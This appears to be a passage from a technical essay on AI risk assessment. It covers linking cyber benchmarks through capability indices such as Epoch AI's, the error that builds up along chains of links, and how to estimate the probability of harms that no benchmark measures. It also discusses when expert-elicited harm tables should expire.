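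A harm table needs only a prediction of how a new model would have scored on the old benchmark, not full equating. The National Research Council calls such a prediction "projection". But projection works in only one direction. Suppose scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. A model 2 standard deviations above average on the new benchmark then has a predicted score 1.6 standard deviations above average on the old one. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28, not 2. So an analyst has to estimate the relationship in the direction they will use it.

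### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, links dozens of benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. It is based on item response theory, a family of models that testing agencies use to put questions and people on the same scale. The simplest of these, the Rasch model, gives the probability of solving a task as

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

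where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. SaferAI's nine-in-ten standard for a solvable task means that θ exceeds *b* by at least 2.2.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is a model's capability, and *D* and α are a benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark with a steep slope has tasks of similar difficulty, so a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Epoch AI notes that such benchmarks are likely to saturate quickly.

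Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these would have done little to connect the benchmarks. They looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

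Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 about 2.65, and the best models improved by roughly 0.55 a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses larger numbers for the public index, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a medium-effort version of GPT-5 at 150. By 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

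The formula is simple but fits fairly well. On average, it explains 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. It also gives sensible results when a benchmark saturates. A capability estimate that predicts a score of 99.5% fits a perfect score almost as well as one that predicts 99.99%, so a saturated benchmark mainly sets a minimum for the model's capability. Harder benchmarks determine how far above that minimum the model is.

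The index is less reliable for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates their difficulty, because most models tested on them score close to zero. The curve is nearly flat near zero, so models score almost the same on a hard benchmark as on an extremely hard one.

### Converting a table

Suppose the old benchmark has a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 1.5, and the new one has a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2.5. Rearranging the formula turns a score into a capability:

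*C* = *D* + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

A score of 95% on the old benchmark corresponds to a capability of 1.5 + 2.94/4, or about 2.24. A model with that capability should score about 31% on the new benchmark. In the other direction, a score of 70% on the new benchmark corresponds to a capability of 2.78, which predicts a score of 99% on the old one.

The table below adds some invented harm probabilities from experts who considered scores of up to 95% on the old benchmark.

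| Old benchmark | Capability | New benchmark | Experts' harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 5% | 30% |
| 80% | 1.85 | 12% | 40% |
| 95% | 2.24 | 31% | 50% |
| 98% | 2.50 | 50% | None |
| 99% | 2.78 | 70% | None |
| 99.9% | 3.23 | 90% | None |

Linking converts the three existing rows to scores on the new benchmark, where they all fall in the bottom third of the scale. It gives no harm probabilities for higher scores, because the experts never considered models that strong. For a model scoring 70% on the new benchmark, the analyst still has only the old lower bound on the harm probability, "at least 50%". Adding rows for higher scores would require eliciting new estimates from experts, which is slow and expensive.

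The link is still useful above the old ceiling because it shows how far past the ceiling a model is. If experts have already estimated harm for models well beyond the hardest task, the analyst can use the linked capability to find the model's point on the experts' curve.

Linking is least precise near the old benchmark's ceiling, where analysts most need it. With 40 tasks, a score of 95% has a sampling error of about 3 points. That error makes a large difference to the conversion, because 92% on the old benchmark corresponds to 24% on the new one and 98% corresponds to 48%.

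Overestimating the new benchmark's difficulty makes models look more dangerous than they are. If the analyst estimates the difficulty at 2.5 but it is actually 2.2, a model that scores 31% has a capability of 1.94, not 2.24. It would score about 85% on the old benchmark, but the analyst would use the table's row for 95%. The error should shrink as stronger models take the new benchmark and their scores reach the steep part of the curve.

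There is also reason to ask the experts again about the rows that do carry over. Group B in the Cybench pilot doubted that skill at solving puzzles transfers to real attacks. If the new benchmark simulates whole attacks, a model that scores 31% has completed some of them. Group B might well give that model a higher probability than they gave an equally capable model tested on puzzles. The linked row would leave out this new information.

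### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In June 2026 Epoch AI applied a modified version of its method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check the claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance. Sceptics doubted the claim because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. On the resulting cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

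Part of the confusion came from older benchmarks near saturation, such as Cybench and CyberGym, which left Mythos Preview little room to score higher than GPT-5.5. Newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed the gap clearly. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's test of attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited every flaw it tried in SCONE-Bench, so even this index includes a censored score.

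People were also comparing two versions of Mythos Preview. An early internal version was close to GPT-5.5. In April, Anthropic gave a much stronger version to companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and that version completed *Cooling Tower* in the Institute's tests. A conversion between benchmarks is misleading if the two scores come from different versions of a model with the same name.

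Epoch AI also had to decide what counted as a perfect score. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum. Its conclusions held for any maximum of at least 50%. For CyberGym it used 95%, which it suspected was still too high.

The assumed maximum score matters more for models that score close to it. If a benchmark has a slope of 4 and a model scores 88%, lowering the assumed maximum from 100% to 95% raises the model's estimated capability by 0.13 units. Lowering it to 90% instead raises the estimate by 0.45 units, or about ten months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

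The cyber index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker may also have to find the flaw, and the evidence for a big advance in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

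Mythos Preview may have been better at finding flaws, or organisations may have searched harder because Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free usage. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was much better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

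This split matters for a table about a particular step in an attack. A gang that breaks in through a publicly known flaw could benefit from everything the cyber index measures. If the gang has to find the flaw first, a higher index value may not mean a similar increase in its chance of success.

### Too few models in common

A model helps link two benchmarks only if neither of its scores is close to 0% or 100%. In the worked example, a model scores between 5% and 95% on the old benchmark if its capability is between 0.76 and 2.24, and on the new one if its capability is between 1.52 and 3.48. These ranges overlap by 0.72 units, or about 16 months of progress by the best models. Older models would fail almost everything on the new benchmark, and newer ones would solve almost everything on the old one.

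This makes it important to test older models on a new benchmark while those models are still available. Usable public data for Cybench are limited. The collection by Krsteski and colleagues includes detailed results for only 15 Cybench tasks and eight agents. Anthropic has a similar problem with its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds many internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's data. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, the internal and public results have so few connections that the two sets of index values are not directly comparable.

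If too few models have taken both benchmarks, analysts could connect the benchmarks with other information, such as scores on a third test. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, studied this approach for school-leaving exams that shared no questions. In simulations, they connected the exams through students' scores on another exam. When that other exam had an easier and a harder version, treating the two versions as the same biased the results. Equating those versions first reduced the bias.

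AI companies also change their tests without renaming them. OpenAI used one setup for its hacking puzzles up to o3 and another from GPT-5 onwards, and Epoch AI treated the results as two separate benchmarks in its cyber index.

### Several skills on one scale

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the paper's index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a link between these benchmarks were based mostly on Claude models, it would therefore underestimate a Gemini model's score on GeoBench.

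Dorans et al. (2014), in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, explain that scores from two tests can be equated even if each test measures a complex mixture of skills, as long as the mixture is the same. Equating becomes a problem when the mixtures differ, as they do between contest puzzles and attacks on real browsers.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to solve this by scoring each model on four abilities instead of one. It also includes human test-takers, who easily do some tasks that AI models find hard, so a single scale of difficulty is hard to defend. Four abilities describe models better but would make a harm table much harder to fill in. With five levels of each ability, experts would have to consider 625 combinations.

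A high correlation between two benchmarks doesn't prove that they measure the same skill. Models improve at many things each year, so scores on different skills can rise together. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale from 64 benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date. A better check is to compare models released at about the same time. If those that do well on the old benchmark don't tend to do well on the new one, the correlation comes mostly from general progress and might not hold when a developer concentrates on one skill.

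Links that are accurate at first can also go out of date. The National Research Council reports that students' scores in Kentucky and North Carolina rose somewhat more on the state tests than on the national one. Teachers had probably adapted their lessons to the state tests, so a given state score came to correspond to a lower national score than before. Developers who train models on tasks resembling one of two linked benchmarks would cause the same problem.

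A link between two AI benchmarks may not stay useful for long, because the benchmarks change. In the early 1970s, the US government paid $1 million to link eight reading tests used by most states. The results were accurate enough to be useful, but the tests had changed so much that the study was obsolete when it came out. AI benchmarks change faster than those reading tests did.

### Errors along a chain

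If Cybench is eventually three benchmarks behind the current one, an analyst may have to convert a score three times. Each conversion adds error. With a standard error of 0.15 capability units per link and independent errors, the total is

√(0.15² + 0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.26

That is nearly six months of progress by the best models. On the old benchmark in the worked example, an error of 0.26 could turn a predicted score of 50% into 74%, so the analyst would use the wrong row of the table.

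The errors may not be independent. The analyst estimates the links from some of the same scores used to estimate the models' capabilities, so one unusual result can affect both. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues warn in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) that treating linking error as independent misstates the uncertainty. If all three errors in the example were in the same direction, they would add up to 0.45 instead of 0.26.

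Jewsbury and colleagues work on Duolingo's English test, which constantly gains new questions. They draw many plausible sets of question difficulties and work out a separate conversion for each, instead of calculating one best conversion and adding an error margin. The spread of the results includes the uncertainty in the link and its connection to other errors. When they combined four quarters of data this way, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from analysing all the data at once. An analyst could use the same approach for a chain of AI benchmarks and carry each set of plausible values through to a harm probability. But Duolingo had hundreds of thousands of test-takers each quarter, while AI benchmarks often have scores for only a few dozen models.

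Analysts can avoid some of this error by linking the current benchmark directly to the old one, if enough models have scores on both. Fitting all the benchmarks together, as Epoch AI does, also makes better use of the available scores. But it can't link two benchmarks directly if no model has scores on both, so a capability estimate at one end of the scale still depends on all the links in between.

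### Checking the benchmarks that hold the scale together

Zhu's capability scale relies on ten benchmarks to connect older and newer models. Each had at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and still distinguished between the later models. Zhu fitted these ten first and held their difficulties and slopes fixed while adding the others. This keeps new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the scale, but any fault in the ten affects the whole scale.

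To look for faults in the linking benchmarks, Zhu tested whether models of equal estimated capability but different release years scored the same on each one. If newer models do better than their capability predicts, they may have trained on the questions. The check could cover nine benchmarks, and on six of them scores differed by release year among models of equal estimated capability. That is consistent with leaked questions, but models from different years differ in other ways too. Zhu had planned a more direct comparison of models released before and after each benchmark, but seven of the ten benchmarks were older than nearly all the models.

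Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly affected the ranking of the models, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The distances between models changed much more, which mattered because Zhu was using the scale to estimate how fast AI prices fall for a given level of capability. Without allowing for measurement error, the estimated annual fall was 59% with all ten benchmarks and 32% without the six. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance to allow for that error, the estimates were 40% and 29%, and that smaller difference could be due to chance.

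A harm table depends on how far apart models are in capability as well as how they rank. If the harm probability rises by 10 percentage points for each unit of capability, an analyst needs to know whether a new model is one unit or two above the last row. So agreement between rankings is not enough to validate a link. Analysts should also remove suspect benchmarks, refit the scale and check how much the harm probabilities change.

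### Adding harder tasks to an existing scale

Evaluators can keep adding harder tasks to a benchmark instead of replacing it. Moses describes how testing agencies do this with a calibrated item bank, a collection of questions whose difficulties they have already estimated. They give test-takers a mix of old and new questions, estimate the test-takers' ability from the old ones, and use those estimates to place the new ones on the same scale.

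AI researchers can often link tasks through common test-takers instead. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had results for more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into groups of at least 100 questions and estimated difficulties separately within each group. Because every model had answered every question, they could align the groups on one scale. Their formula also allows for weak models getting some answers right by luck. Long hacking tasks cost much more to run than these short questions, so few hacking benchmarks will have results from thousands of models.

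Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use only nine reference models but run each one 40 times on every task. They hold the estimated task difficulties fixed and use the tasks to place new models on the scale. If a new model is too strong for the existing tasks, a search program combines basic requests with extra complications until it finds tasks that the model passes about half the time. Under the Rasch model, these tasks are the most informative, and one attempt at a task with a 50% success rate provides as much information about ability as nearly nine attempts at a task with a 97% success rate.

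The nine reference models then try the new tasks, and the researchers use the results to place the tasks on the old scale. This works only if at least some of the models have a reasonable chance of success. If all nine fail every time, the researchers can't tell whether the tasks are slightly or far beyond the models' ability. The same problem leads Epoch AI's method to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. The panel therefore needs stronger models as the tasks get harder. Wang and colleagues tested their method on refusals, following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a user, so it is unclear how well it would work for hacking.

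One advantage of an expanding bank over a new benchmark is that the old tasks keep their places on the scale, so the organisers of a harm table could show experts a few of the new, harder tasks and ask only for the missing rows. Repeating one or two old rows would still be useful, because a different group of experts, or the same group a year later, might give different probabilities for the same tasks.

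## How much probability belongs to dangers no benchmark measures?

Harder tasks can extend a score-to-harm table to stronger models, but only for the harms already in it. The full probability of harm from a model with score *s* has two parts:

P(harm | *s*) = P(harm by a listed pathway | *s*) + P(harm only by another route | *s*)

The second part is the catch-all probability. An analyst who reports the first part as the total treats the second as zero, perhaps without noticing. SaferAI did this knowingly when it set the leak term in its risk models to zero.

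If the listed pathways have a 10% chance of causing some harm and all other routes have an independent 2% chance, the total is 11.8%, so leaving out the other routes makes little difference. If the listed pathways have only a 0.1% chance, the total is about 2.1%, roughly 20 times the table's figure.

### Known gaps and unknown ones

Some of the missing probability belongs to dangers that analysts can name but have no benchmark for, such as the deception of employees. Experts can estimate the probability of such a danger without a benchmark score and give it its own line in the table.

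Crimes that nobody commits yet are harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Without AI, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so experts have no starting figure to adjust. Murray and colleagues say that completely new threats, which they call unknown unknowns, would need a different approach from theirs.

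A familiar crime can also involve an ability that no benchmark measures. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that late-2025 AI would slightly reduce the risk of espionage by a state. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to do most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. Cybench tests models on puzzles and BountyBench tests them on separate flaws, but neither tests whether a model can run a campaign with little supervision. Anthropic discovered this ability by investigating suspicious activity on its own service. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, so the campaign doesn't refute the simulated experts' estimate, but it shows that misuse can reveal an ability before these benchmarks do.

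### Leaving room for hypotheses nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories. In Bayesian reasoning, a person assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives. A hypothesis outside the set has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true, but he advised against giving it a numerical probability.

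Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues from the history of science that researchers repeatedly fail to think of theories that later generations accept, which he calls unconceived alternatives. One example, described in *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), is Lord Kelvin's calculation from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not allow for the heat from radioactive decay because nobody knew that radioactivity existed. Such cases are a good reason to give the catch-all a probability above zero, but they don't show how high it should be.

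Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, work out how someone could reason with a catch-all of unknown size. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive. The chance of that is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless, so carelessness looks like a far better explanation. But the result is so unlikely under both hypotheses that she thinks of a third, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positive tests certain. If she considered all three equally likely before the tests, contamination is now 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

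Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways to handle the catch-all before the inspector thinks of contamination. In the "vocal" version, she writes the catch-all's probability as an unknown, τ, and keeps it in every calculation. In the "silent" version, she makes all her probabilities conditional on one of her listed hypotheses being true. Either way, she can compare the listed hypotheses but can't say how probable any of them is overall. The paper recommends using the silent version until a new hypothesis appears, then taking that hypothesis's probability out of the catch-all.

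A risk analyst can use most of this. Analysts who decline to put a number on unlisted dangers would state that their harm table covers listed pathways only. An incident that is very unlikely under every listed pathway would prompt a search for a new one. But unlike rival theories, several dangers can be real at once, and each adds to the total risk. If analysts discover that AI agents can spread a new kind of worm, ransomware doesn't become less likely, so they should move the worm's probability from the catch-all to a new row and leave the other rows alone. If the catch-all was zero, adding the new row raises the total.

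### Why evidence says so little about the catch-all

To update the catch-all, an analyst needs to know how probable the evidence would be if some unlisted danger existed:

P(evidence | catch-all) = Σ P(evidence | *H*) × P(*H* | catch-all)

The sum runs over every hypothesis *H* that nobody has formulated, so no one can calculate it. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints an old argument among statisticians about this. Barnard insisted that hypotheses be defined well enough to give probabilities for the data. Lindley replied that a Bayesian's probabilities hold only among the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if someone has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Bartlett objected that this would be inconsistent, since the new idea's probability would be zero one day and positive the next. Lindley answered that he could keep a small probability, ε, in reserve,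 but Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that some serious unlisted danger exists, and a year passes without any sign of it. If such a danger would have had a 90% chance of producing visible signs by then, the probability falls to about 1%. If it would have had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to about 9%. The analyst can't tell how far to lower the estimate without knowing what the danger is.

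Updating after an incident has the opposite problem, because analysts can always invent a pathway that fits past incidents perfectly. If they give it full credit for that fit, they may keep adopting false explanations. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that someone following the proposal of Wenmackers and Romeijn may never settle on the true hypothesis, even with unlimited data. In the paper's repaired version, a new hypothesis gains no advantage from explaining old evidence, and only new data can raise its probability. That precaution is sensible for a pathway somebody thought of after reading about an attack, but it would be too strict for the food inspector, who can reasonably suspect her test strips straight away.

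### How people judge "everything else"

Experts' direct estimates of the catch-all may be unreliable because people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this tendency in their 1978 paper *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree for a car that won't start had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch.

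| Tree shown to students | Share given to "all other problems" |
|---|---|
| All seven branches | 7.8% |
| Three named branches removed: what the share should have been | 46.8% |
| Three named branches removed: what students answered | 14.0% |

The students who saw the full tree gave a total of 39% to the three branches missing from the shorter tree. Those who saw the shorter tree should have moved all of that to "all other problems", but they moved only about a sixth of it. The rest went to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics did better but still moved only about half of what they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

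The experiments also showed that splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler explain both effects by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis *H* against an alternative *A* is

P(*H* rather than *A*) = s(*H*) / (s(*H*) + s(*A*))

where s is support, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. A detailed description brings more to mind than a vague one. If the listed dangers have a support of 6 and "anything else" has a support of 2, people will give "anything else" a 25% chance. If the organisers replace it with three specific examples, each with a support of 1.5, the chance rises to 43%, although the examples cover no more than "anything else" did.

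There may be other explanations too. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three: that people can't think of the missing causes, that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust the tree to be complete. The explanation matters when designing an elicitation, because examples help people who can't think of the missing dangers, but people who trust the list too much may need a warning that it is incomplete.

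### Putting the question to experts

An organiser who asks "and what about everything else?" at the end of a long session will probably get a figure that is too low. It would be better for experts to write down their own dangers before seeing the organisers' list, and then to estimate the rest with those suggestions in front of them. Asking about frequencies also helps, because Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts of an event exceed their estimate for the whole by less when they estimate frequencies instead of probabilities. The organiser could ask, "Of the next 100 serious crimes committed with AI, how many will follow a route that is not on this list?"

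Listing too many examples of unmeasured dangers could push experts' estimates too high. Organisers could give one group of experts a catch-all category without examples and another group the same category with examples, then publish both results. The difference would show how much the wording matters, but not which estimate is right.

The car experiment also suggests a check. Organisers could remove a known danger from the list they show to half the experts and see whether the catch-all rises by that danger's usual share. If it rises by only half as much, they know that these experts underestimate dangers missing from the list. But the organisers should not simply double the catch-all, because specialists may notice that ransomware is missing and still overlook a danger that nobody has described.

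### Counting new types of incident

Incident records offer another way to set a figure. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a type never seen before:

P(new type) ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of observations and *n*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If analysts have recorded 40 incidents of AI misuse, and six of them are the only ones of their type, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 6/40, or 0.15.

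Of the 40 incidents in the records, only the six unique ones would each have been new to someone who had seen the other 39. If the next incident resembles one drawn at random from the records, its chance of being new is therefore about 6 in 40, or 15%.

The estimate is rough because there are so few records. If three other types occurred exactly twice, the usual approximation gives a 95% range from zero to about 31%. The estimate also depends on how analysts define a type. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but increasingly only steals them. An analyst who counts theft alone as a separate type will have more types, and probably more that occur only once. The estimate is 100% if every incident counts as its own type, and zero if they all count as "computer crime".

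A bigger problem is that the method assumes past and future incidents come from the same mix of types. A new model can change the mix by making new crimes possible. Suppose that after its release, 20% of incidents are of types that no earlier model allowed. The other 80% still follow the old mix, with a 15% chance of being new. The chance that the next incident is new is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.32

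This is more than double the estimate, and no one could have detected the error from the 40 records. The error would be largest just after the release of a much stronger model, when the estimate would be most useful.

Analysts can check for this problem by looking at when each type first appeared. If five of the six unique incidents are among the latest ten, the mix is probably changing, and the recent rate of new types is a better guide than the overall rate. But using the recent rate assumes the next model will create new types about as fast as the last one did.

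Even if correct, the estimate gives the share of incidents that will be of a new kind, not the probability of harm, so an analyst has to multiply it by the number of incidents expected. With 20 incidents a year, an estimate of 0.15 means about three of a new kind. The calculation gives a new kind of spam the same weight as a new kind of biological attack. It therefore suits common crimes better than catastrophes, which leave few records or none.

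### Allowing for a flawed argument

For catastrophes, Ord and colleagues start from the chance that the risk assessment itself is wrong. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the assessment's argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

An assessment gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the assessment's argument *A* is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

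The chance that a risk assessment has a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and papers can have serious flaws without being retracted. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which is similar to an assessment that misses a pathway to harm. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

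The same formula works for a harm table if *A* means that the list of pathways is complete enough. Suppose the listed pathways give a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the list misses something important, in which case the total risk would be 2% a year. The overall figure is then 0.195% a year, almost double. For a common harm, such as the one with a 58% probability in the last row of the Cybench pilot, the allowance for missing pathways hardly matters, and the experts' disagreements are a much bigger source of error.

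Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed assessment could just as easily overstate a risk as understate it, but they point out that when an assessment gives a tiny probability, nearly any other value is higher. The allowance for flaws can never reach zero, because no argument is certain, but it can shrink if several independent arguments support the same conclusion. Physicists used three to show that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. First, the black holes should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced similar ones that did no damage. Third, if both of those arguments failed, the survival of old, dense stars would show that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

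### What nuclear regulators do about missing accidents

Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete lists of possible accidents for decades. They call the risk from whatever an analysis leaves out "completeness uncertainty", and they distinguish it from doubts about the analysis's figures or equations. American regulators treat known and unknown omissions differently. If an analysis leaves out earthquakes, for example, engineers can add a cautious estimate or show that even a pessimistic figure would not change the decision. For accidents nobody has imagined, regulators rely on safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth, meaning several barriers so that no single failure releases radiation.

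Barriers protect against unknown dangers only if no single event can defeat them all. In *Risk*, a guide to controversies over hazards, Fischhoff describes a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all its emergency core-cooling systems because the plant had not kept them physically separate. An AI developer's filters would have the same weakness if one trick got past all of them.

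Devanney's *The NRC's abuse of PRA* accuses America's nuclear regulator of presenting the risk of a release through a few listed paths as the risk of any release. The paper argues that the number of possible paths is infinite, and that the next release will more likely follow an unlisted path than a listed one. The accusation applies equally to a harm table that omits the catch-all. The claim that an unlisted path is more likely needs more support, because infinitely many paths can have a small total probability. If the first unlisted path has a probability of one in a thousand and each later one is half as likely as the one before, their probabilities add up to only two in a thousand.

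### Is any number better than none?

Critics of catch-all figures object that they are arbitrary. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises a wider habit of giving an implausible claim a probability such as 1% without new evidence, then relying on the high stakes to make it important. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which presents a model for judging whether AI systems are conscious, raises a similar worry. It considers reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X" but leaves it out for lack of a good way to decide how much to reserve or what the theory would predict. It warns that its list of theories is incomplete and suggests that readers who think the list covers too little look at the results for each theory separately.

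An arbitrary catch-all figure can also outweigh the rest of the table. If the listed pathways have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the catch-all is 1%, a developer that removes nine-tenths of the listed risk lowers the total by only about 8%. It might reasonably decide that the safeguards are not worthwhile. A catch-all that is the same in every row doesn't help compare models either. It should presumably rise with capability, but experts would have to guess how fast.

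*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) shows how large these allowances can get. It suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the collider's safety assessment was flawed, based partly on how often leading journals publish statistical errors, and concludes that this chance accounts for most of the upper limit on the risk. That limit is correct, but it would be far too high as an estimate, because a flawed proof of safety doesn't make disaster certain. An estimate also requires P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster if the proof is flawed, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part of their formula to estimate.

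Leaving the catch-all out is arbitrary too, since it amounts to choosing zero. Analysts can instead print it on a separate line, so that readers can see how much of the risk comes from each part and replace the figure with their own. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single value. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does something similar for a disputed theory in physics, calculating results for an optimist and a pessimist who differ only in how much probability they give to alternative explanations, including ones nobody has thought of. If both ends of the range lead to the same decision, the exact figure doesn't matter for that decision.

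Analysts can also start from an acceptable level of risk and work backwards, as Ord and colleagues do for the collider. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. For an AI model, suppose a regulator's limit is a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the listed pathways account for 0.6%. The developer would then have to argue that everything else adds less than 0.4%. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't make the argument easier to judge, and a strict regulator could use this requirement to block any model.

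A developer can also prepare for unlisted dangers without estimating a catch-all probability. It can release a model to a small group first, watch for uses that fit no listed pathway, and restrict access when it finds a serious one, though it has to define "serious". This approach works best for harms that start small, like the espionage campaign that Anthropic noticed and stopped. If the first sign of a new danger is a catastrophe, restricting access then is too late, so the developer has to decide beforehand how much precaution to take against unknown risks.

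## When should an elicited table expire?

A table's probabilities go out of date even if it allows for unlisted dangers, because models, criminals and defences all change after the experts have answered. The publisher should therefore say in advance when people must stop relying on the table and who must ask the experts again.

### Dates, limits and events

A calendar date is the simplest expiry rule. It protects against slow changes that nobody would report as an event, such as the shift in default rates at a given credit score. The table also expires even if its owner has forgotten about it.

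A fixed expiry date doesn't account for events that happen before it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts about AI in successive rounds. In the ninth, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds. The round closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not settle the question, because both models had already been released, but it might well have changed the experts' answers.

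Under a capability limit, the table expires when the strongest models get close to the top score level. This limit signals saturation, but not changes that don't affect scores, such as better defences or a new kind of crime. It also requires somebody to test new models promptly. METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may publish a model's result late or skip the model entirely.

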